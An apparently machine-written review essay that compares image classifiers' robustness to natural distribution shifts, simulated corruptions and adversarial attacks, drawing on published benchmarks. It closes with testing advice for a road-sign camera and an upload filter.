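A natural distribution shift is a difference between training and test photographs that does not come from editing them. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 natural and synthetic conditions. The natural test sets included ImageNetV2, which was collected by repeating the original ImageNet procedure, and ObjectNet, which shows everyday objects from many angles and against many backgrounds.

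More accurate networks tend to do better on every test set, so Taori and colleagues first removed that effect. They took 78 networks with ordinary training and fitted a line that predicts accuracy on the new photographs, $\beta(x)$, from accuracy $x$ on the standard test set:

$$\operatorname{logit}\beta(x)=a\,\operatorname{logit}x+b,\qquad \operatorname{logit}x=\ln\frac{x}{1-x}.$$

The effective robustness of a network $f$ is its distance above that line,

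$$\rho(f)=\mathrm{acc}_2(f)-\beta\big(\mathrm{acc}_1(f)\big),$$

where $\mathrm{acc}_1$ is accuracy on the standard photographs and $\mathrm{acc}_2$ is accuracy on the new ones. In their example, one network falls from 80% to 75% and another from 90% to 76%. The second is still slightly more accurate on the new photographs, but only because it started ten points ahead.

They then compared effective robustness on natural photographs with robustness to corruptions and to PGD attacks, but did not use FGSM. The table gives Pearson correlations across the networks with robustness training or extra training data.

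| Natural photographs | Corruptions | PGD attacks |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | 0.24 | −0.05 |
| ObjectNet | −0.01 | −0.26 |
| ImageNet-Vid-Robust, single video frames | 0.61 | 0.30 |
| YTBB-Robust, single video frames | 0.52 | 0.36 |

Taori and colleagues conclude that synthetic robustness is at most a weak predictor of natural robustness. That is fair for the attacks, but for corruptions the two correlations above 0.5 are too large to dismiss, and the paper does not explain them. Video frames often contain motion blur and compression damage, which would make them more like ImageNet-C than the other two sets are.

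The low figure for ImageNetV2 is also weaker evidence against the corruption score than it seems. Clean accuracy predicted the ordinary networks' results there almost perfectly, and the best of the more accurate networks beat the prediction by only about two points, so there was very little left for a corruption score to explain. There is no particular reason to expect more fog or blur in ImageNetV2 than in the original ImageNet, so it cannot test whether ImageNet-C predicts errors on foggy or blurry photographs.

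Much of ObjectNet's difficulty comes from clutter around the objects, which neither noise nor a gradient step reproduces. In *Contemplating Real-World Object Classification*, Borji (2021) drew boxes around the objects in 18,574 of its photographs and gave networks only the contents of each box. Accuracy rose by about 20 to 30 percentage points. For bananas, one of the easiest classes once boxed, it rose from 27% to 70%.

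Adversarial training did help with one natural change, the slight differences between neighboring video frames. Taori and colleagues also scored networks on the worst of the 20 or so frames around a chosen one, all of which look alike to people. Adversarially trained networks gave steadier answers from frame to frame, with an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on one video set and 4.9 on the other. But they started from lower accuracy, and adversarially trained versions of ResNet-50 were still 8.5 and 0.7 points less accurate on the worst frames than an ordinary ResNet-50.

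### Real blur, paintings and street views

In *The Many Faces of Robustness*, Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2020) sought to refute the claim that results on synthetic tests are unrelated to results on real photographs. They collected 1,000 photographs from Flickr by searching for the names of ImageNet classes together with the word "blurry", and compared errors on these with errors on the four simulated blurs in ImageNet-C. DeepAugment, a training method in the table, distorts training pictures by passing them through an image-processing network with randomly altered weights. Every model in the table except the last is a version of ResNet-50.

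| Error rate | Clean | Simulated blur | Real blur |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 23.9% | 65% | 58.7% |
| Pretraining on ImageNet-21K | 22.4% | 59% | 54.8% |
| AugMix | 22.5% | 54% | 54.4% |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 24.2% | 45% | 51.7% |
| Adversarial training, 4/255 | 46.2% | 74% | 71.6% |
| ResNet-152, ordinary training | 21.7% | 58% | 54.3% |

Hendrycks and colleagues tested ten networks, which ranked in nearly the same order on simulated blur as on real blur, with a rank correlation of 0.94. They did not correct for clean accuracy, but their figures give a rank correlation of only 0.47 between clean error and error on real blur. Error on simulated blur therefore predicts error on real blur much better than clean accuracy does, which is the comparison that Taori and colleagues asked for.

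Error on simulated blur predicts how networks rank on real blur better than it predicts the size of their gains. DeepAugment and AugMix together cut the error on simulated blur by 20 points but the error on real blur by only seven. Each real-blur figure is based on 1,000 photographs and has a margin of error of about three points either way, so the networks between 54% and 55% are effectively tied.

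Some of the gains extended beyond blur. On ImageNet-R, a set of paintings, toys, embroidery and other renditions of ImageNet objects, the same two methods lowered ResNet-50's error from 63.9% to 53.2%, while its error on ordinary photographs of those classes stayed at about 8%. Taori and colleagues later measured an effective robustness of 11.2 points in this case, using their own measure, so both groups found that robustness had improved. They also found that one adversarially trained network had an effective robustness of 22.7 points on the renditions and was 5.7 points more accurate on them than its ordinary counterpart.

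None of the methods helped much with other changes, such as a change of country. Hendrycks and colleagues trained networks to recognise types of business from shopfronts in North America. An ordinary ResNet-50 had an error of 27.2% on new pictures from the same region and 56.7% on pictures from France. Training with noise, AugMix or DeepAugment left the error on the French pictures between 55.4% and 59.1%. A corruption score is thus evidence about how a network handles damage to texture and fine detail, but not about how it handles shopfronts that look different in another country.

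### Photographed snow, fog and night

The best direct comparison for weather comes from segmentation, in which a network labels every pixel instead of classifying the whole picture. In *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) tested networks trained on Cityscapes, a set of street scenes in clear weather. They tested each network on Cityscapes pictures altered with the 15 ImageNet-C corruptions at severity 3, and on ACDC, which contains photographs of similar streets in real fog, rain and snow and at night.

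| Simulated corruption | Real photographs | Correlation of scores |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all 15 | All of ACDC | 0.759 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 |

Agnihotri and colleagues conclude from the first row that simulated corruptions are a reliable substitute for photographs for comparing networks. But they used raw scores, and a network that segments clear streets well will probably do better on both tests, so some of the 0.759 correlation may reflect general accuracy. The same effect should raise the other correlations too, which makes the low figure for fog more striking.

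The cause may be how the fog is made. *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation* (2026) contrasts the fog in ImageNet-C, which is a mathematical operation on the image, with physical simulations that use depth, scene geometry and lighting. Ignoring distance matters more in a street scene than in a close-up of a dog, so the correlation could be higher for classifiers. The brightness corruption makes images lighter, so it seems unlikely to predict errors at night.

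How realistic a simulation looks does not establish how useful it is. Agnihotri and colleagues point out that the simulated snow does not look real to a person, yet it has the highest correlation in the table. In *Scalable Evaluation of the Realism of Synthetic Environmental Augmentations in Images* (2026), a jury of vision-language models accepted 93.3% of the rainy scenes that an image generator had made from clear ones, the same share as for real photographs of rain, but this result concerns only appearance. *CrowdCC* (2026), a benchmark for counting people in crowds, adjusts its rain and snow until selected image statistics match real photographs, but states that this does not show whether robustness rankings carry over.

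Simulated weather can also be too mild. *Rain Beyond Streaks* (2026), another segmentation study, found that networks generally stayed close to their clear-weather performance under two older kinds of simulated rain, which makes that rain less useful for finding weaknesses. The study's own simulator produces wet surfaces as well as falling rain. The paper also reports that including synthetic rain in about 9% of the training images improved results on real rain, with little effect in clear weather.

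### Printing and photographing an FGSM image

An attacker outside the computer cannot edit the camera's output. In their physical-world paper, Kurakin and colleagues tested whether attacked images still fool a network after passing through a printer and a camera. They printed clean and attacked ImageNet pictures on an office printer, photographed the pages by hand with a phone under normal indoor light, and cropped the pictures out automatically. Inception v3 then classified the results. They measured the damage to the attack with a destruction rate,

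$$d=\frac{\sum_k C(X_k)\,\big(1-C(X_k^{\mathrm{adv}})\big)\,C\big(T(X_k^{\mathrm{adv}})\big)}{\sum_k C(X_k)\,\big(1-C(X_k^{\mathrm{adv}})\big)},$$

where $C$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $T$ is the printing and photographing. In words, $d$ is the share of successful attacks that stop working after $T$.

| Attack | Accuracy on attacked files | Accuracy on photographs of them | Accuracy on photographs of clean prints | Destruction rate |
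|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, 16/255 | 36.3% | 36.4% | 79.8% | 12.5% |
| FGSM, 8/255 | 30.4% | 49.0% | 70.6% | 33.3% |
| FGSM, 4/255 | 33.3% | 52.9% | 72.5% | 46.7% |
| FGSM, 2/255 | 35.3% | 54.5% | 65.7% | 61.1% |
| Repeated FGSM, 16/255 | 28.4% | 49.0% | 72.9% | 40.4% |
| Repeated, least likely class, 16/255 | 1.0% | 60.0% | 71.1% | 72.2% |

At 16/255, printing the images reverses the order of the attacks. The repeated least-likely-class attack is by far the most harmful on image files and the least harmful on prints, while plain FGSM keeps nearly all its effect when printed. Kurakin and colleagues suggest that repeated attacks rely on subtler patterns, which printing destroys. Each row is based on about 100 pictures, so differences of less than ten points mean little, but the gaps in destruction rate are much larger.

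An attacker who can choose the picture does better still with FGSM. A second experiment used only pictures for which the attack had already produced a wrong answer with at least 80% confidence before being photographed. At 16/255, the network then classified 5.1% of the FGSM photographs correctly. It classified 60.0% of the repeated FGSM photographs correctly, a higher share than with randomly chosen pictures. High confidence in the wrong answer before photographing seems to be a sign that a repeated attack depends too closely on exact pixel values.

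Kurakin and colleagues also applied simple corruptions to image files attacked at 16/255. Changes in brightness and contrast undid fewer than 5% of the FGSM and repeated FGSM attacks. Blur, noise and JPEG compression undid more, in some cases 80% to 90% of the repeated attacks, but none of the corruptions undid every attack.

The experiment's conditions were easy because, as *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) notes, the prints were directly in front of the camera, with little variation in light, distance or angle. When *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024) repeated the test, printing destroyed the FGSM and PGD changes at budgets from 2/255 to 16/255, and the network classified the photographs correctly. The attacks worked again, often reducing accuracy to zero, when the search used the network's outputs on photographs of the prints instead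 of on the files. The repeat used only six pictures and different equipment, so it doesn't overturn the earlier result, but it suggests that a file-based FGSM score is an unreliable guide to a printed attack, which could be weaker or stronger than the score implies.

### How real attackers behave

In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) object to the small limit on changes. In the usual test, the attacker receives a random picture and may change it by at most ε. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real system whose attackers would have to keep their changes undetectable, and found no convincing case.

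Real attackers usually have more freedom than fast gradient sign tests allow. Someone who illegally streams a pay-per-view boxing match has to get past software that recognises the broadcast, but the viewers want to see the match and will put up with obvious cropping or a border. Someone who posts banned pictures can start from any banned picture. Knocking over a stop sign is easier than designing a subtle pattern for it, and works in any light and from any angle.

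An attacker may only need to submit unaltered pictures until the classifier gets one wrong, which Gilmer and colleagues call the test set attack. Adversarial training often makes this easier. Kaufmann and colleagues tested a ResNet-50 whose clean error was 23.9% with ordinary training and 45.5% after adversarial training at 8/255. If errors are independent, an attacker would need about four tries against the first model and two against the second.

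Gilmer and colleagues also attacked the adversarially trained MNIST network that resists changes of up to 0.3 per pixel. They changed only the background beyond each digit's immediate surroundings, with no limit on the size of the changes. Accuracy fell to 0%, though a person could still read every digit. Drawing random lines across the digits also caused errors, typically within six tries, and required no knowledge of the network.

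Goodfellow, one of the paper's authors, disagrees with part of this in a passage of his own. He argues that security depends on how easily an attacker can find an error, how reliably it recurs and whether it works on other networks. FGSM images are a tiny fraction of all possible images, but anyone can compute one, and most undefended networks misclassify it. A low test error therefore does not protect a network from an attacker who looks for errors deliberately.

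He proposes choosing a network according to how often attackers will be present. Suppose a defence costs $a$ points of clean accuracy and gains $b$ points under attack. If a fraction $q$ of the pictures come from attackers, the defence raises overall accuracy when

$$q>\frac{a}{a+b}.$$

Of Kaufmann and colleagues' two ResNet-50s, the defended one is 21.6 points less accurate on unattacked images and 38.9 points more accurate under PGD at 4/255, so $q$ would have to exceed about 36% to justify the defence. For Goodfellow's own example, adversarial logit pairing, the threshold is only 7.1%. But that figure came from a ten-step attack, and researchers later bypassed the defence with stronger ones, so its true threshold is higher. The formula also counts all errors equally. If one successful attack does far more harm than one ordinary mistake, a much smaller $q$ would justify the defence.

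A simpler argument for small budgets is that they set a minimum requirement. An attacker who may make large changes may also make small ones, so a network that fails at 2/255 also fails against an attacker with a larger budget. This holds for any attacker who can submit exact pixel values. But a network that passes the small test may still fail against larger changes, as the MNIST network shows.

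*Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020) argues that adversarial robustness, properly measured, can serve as a lower bound on robustness to some common corruptions. The bound holds for any corruption that stays within the attack's budget, but most corruptions exceed it. Pepper noise, for example, changes a few pixels by far more than the 0.3 that the MNIST network can resist.

### A road-sign camera and an upload filter

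The corruption score is more useful for a camera that reads road signs, because rain, snow, blur and poor light will cause errors every day without an attacker. The evidence supports using simulated blur and snow to shortlist networks, though the snow result comes from segmentation. Testing for fog, darkness or a move to another country requires photographs from the camera itself. Accuracy on undamaged signs also matters. Gilmer and colleagues see no obvious benefit in a sign reader that resists invisible changes but misreads ordinary signs more often.

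A low FGSM score should not rule out a sign-reading network, since an attacker at the roadside cannot set the camera's pixel values. Physical attacks are still possible. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) describes altered signs that often fooled such networks in drive-by tests. It also reports claims that the changing view from a moving car makes these attacks harmless. The alterations in the best-known work were plainly visible. A maker worried about such attacks should test the network on photographs of stickered signs taken from a moving car. The car must also cope with missing or fallen signs, whatever the classifier's score.

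Attack scores matter most for an upload filter, which blocks banned pictures on a website, because the uploader chooses every pixel and can often try again after a failure. A poor FGSM score is enough to show that the filter is vulnerable, and keeping its weights secret offers limited protection. A filter that scores well on FGSM may still fail against stronger attacks, so the operator should then test it with PGD or AutoAttack and with an attack that needs no gradients. If the site recompresses every upload, the attacks should account for that step, as the successful printed attacks did for the printer.

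Even that would cover only small changes. The operator also needs to test crops, borders, overlaid lines and photographs of a screen, and to count a picture as a failure if any of these gets it past the filter. The corruption score is less important here, but it measures how the filter treats innocent users whose pictures are blurred or heavily compressed. Clean error matters for both groups, since an attacker doesn't need to alter a banned picture that the filter already misses. Unlike the designer of a fixed defence, the operator can use uploads that slip through to train the next version of the filter.
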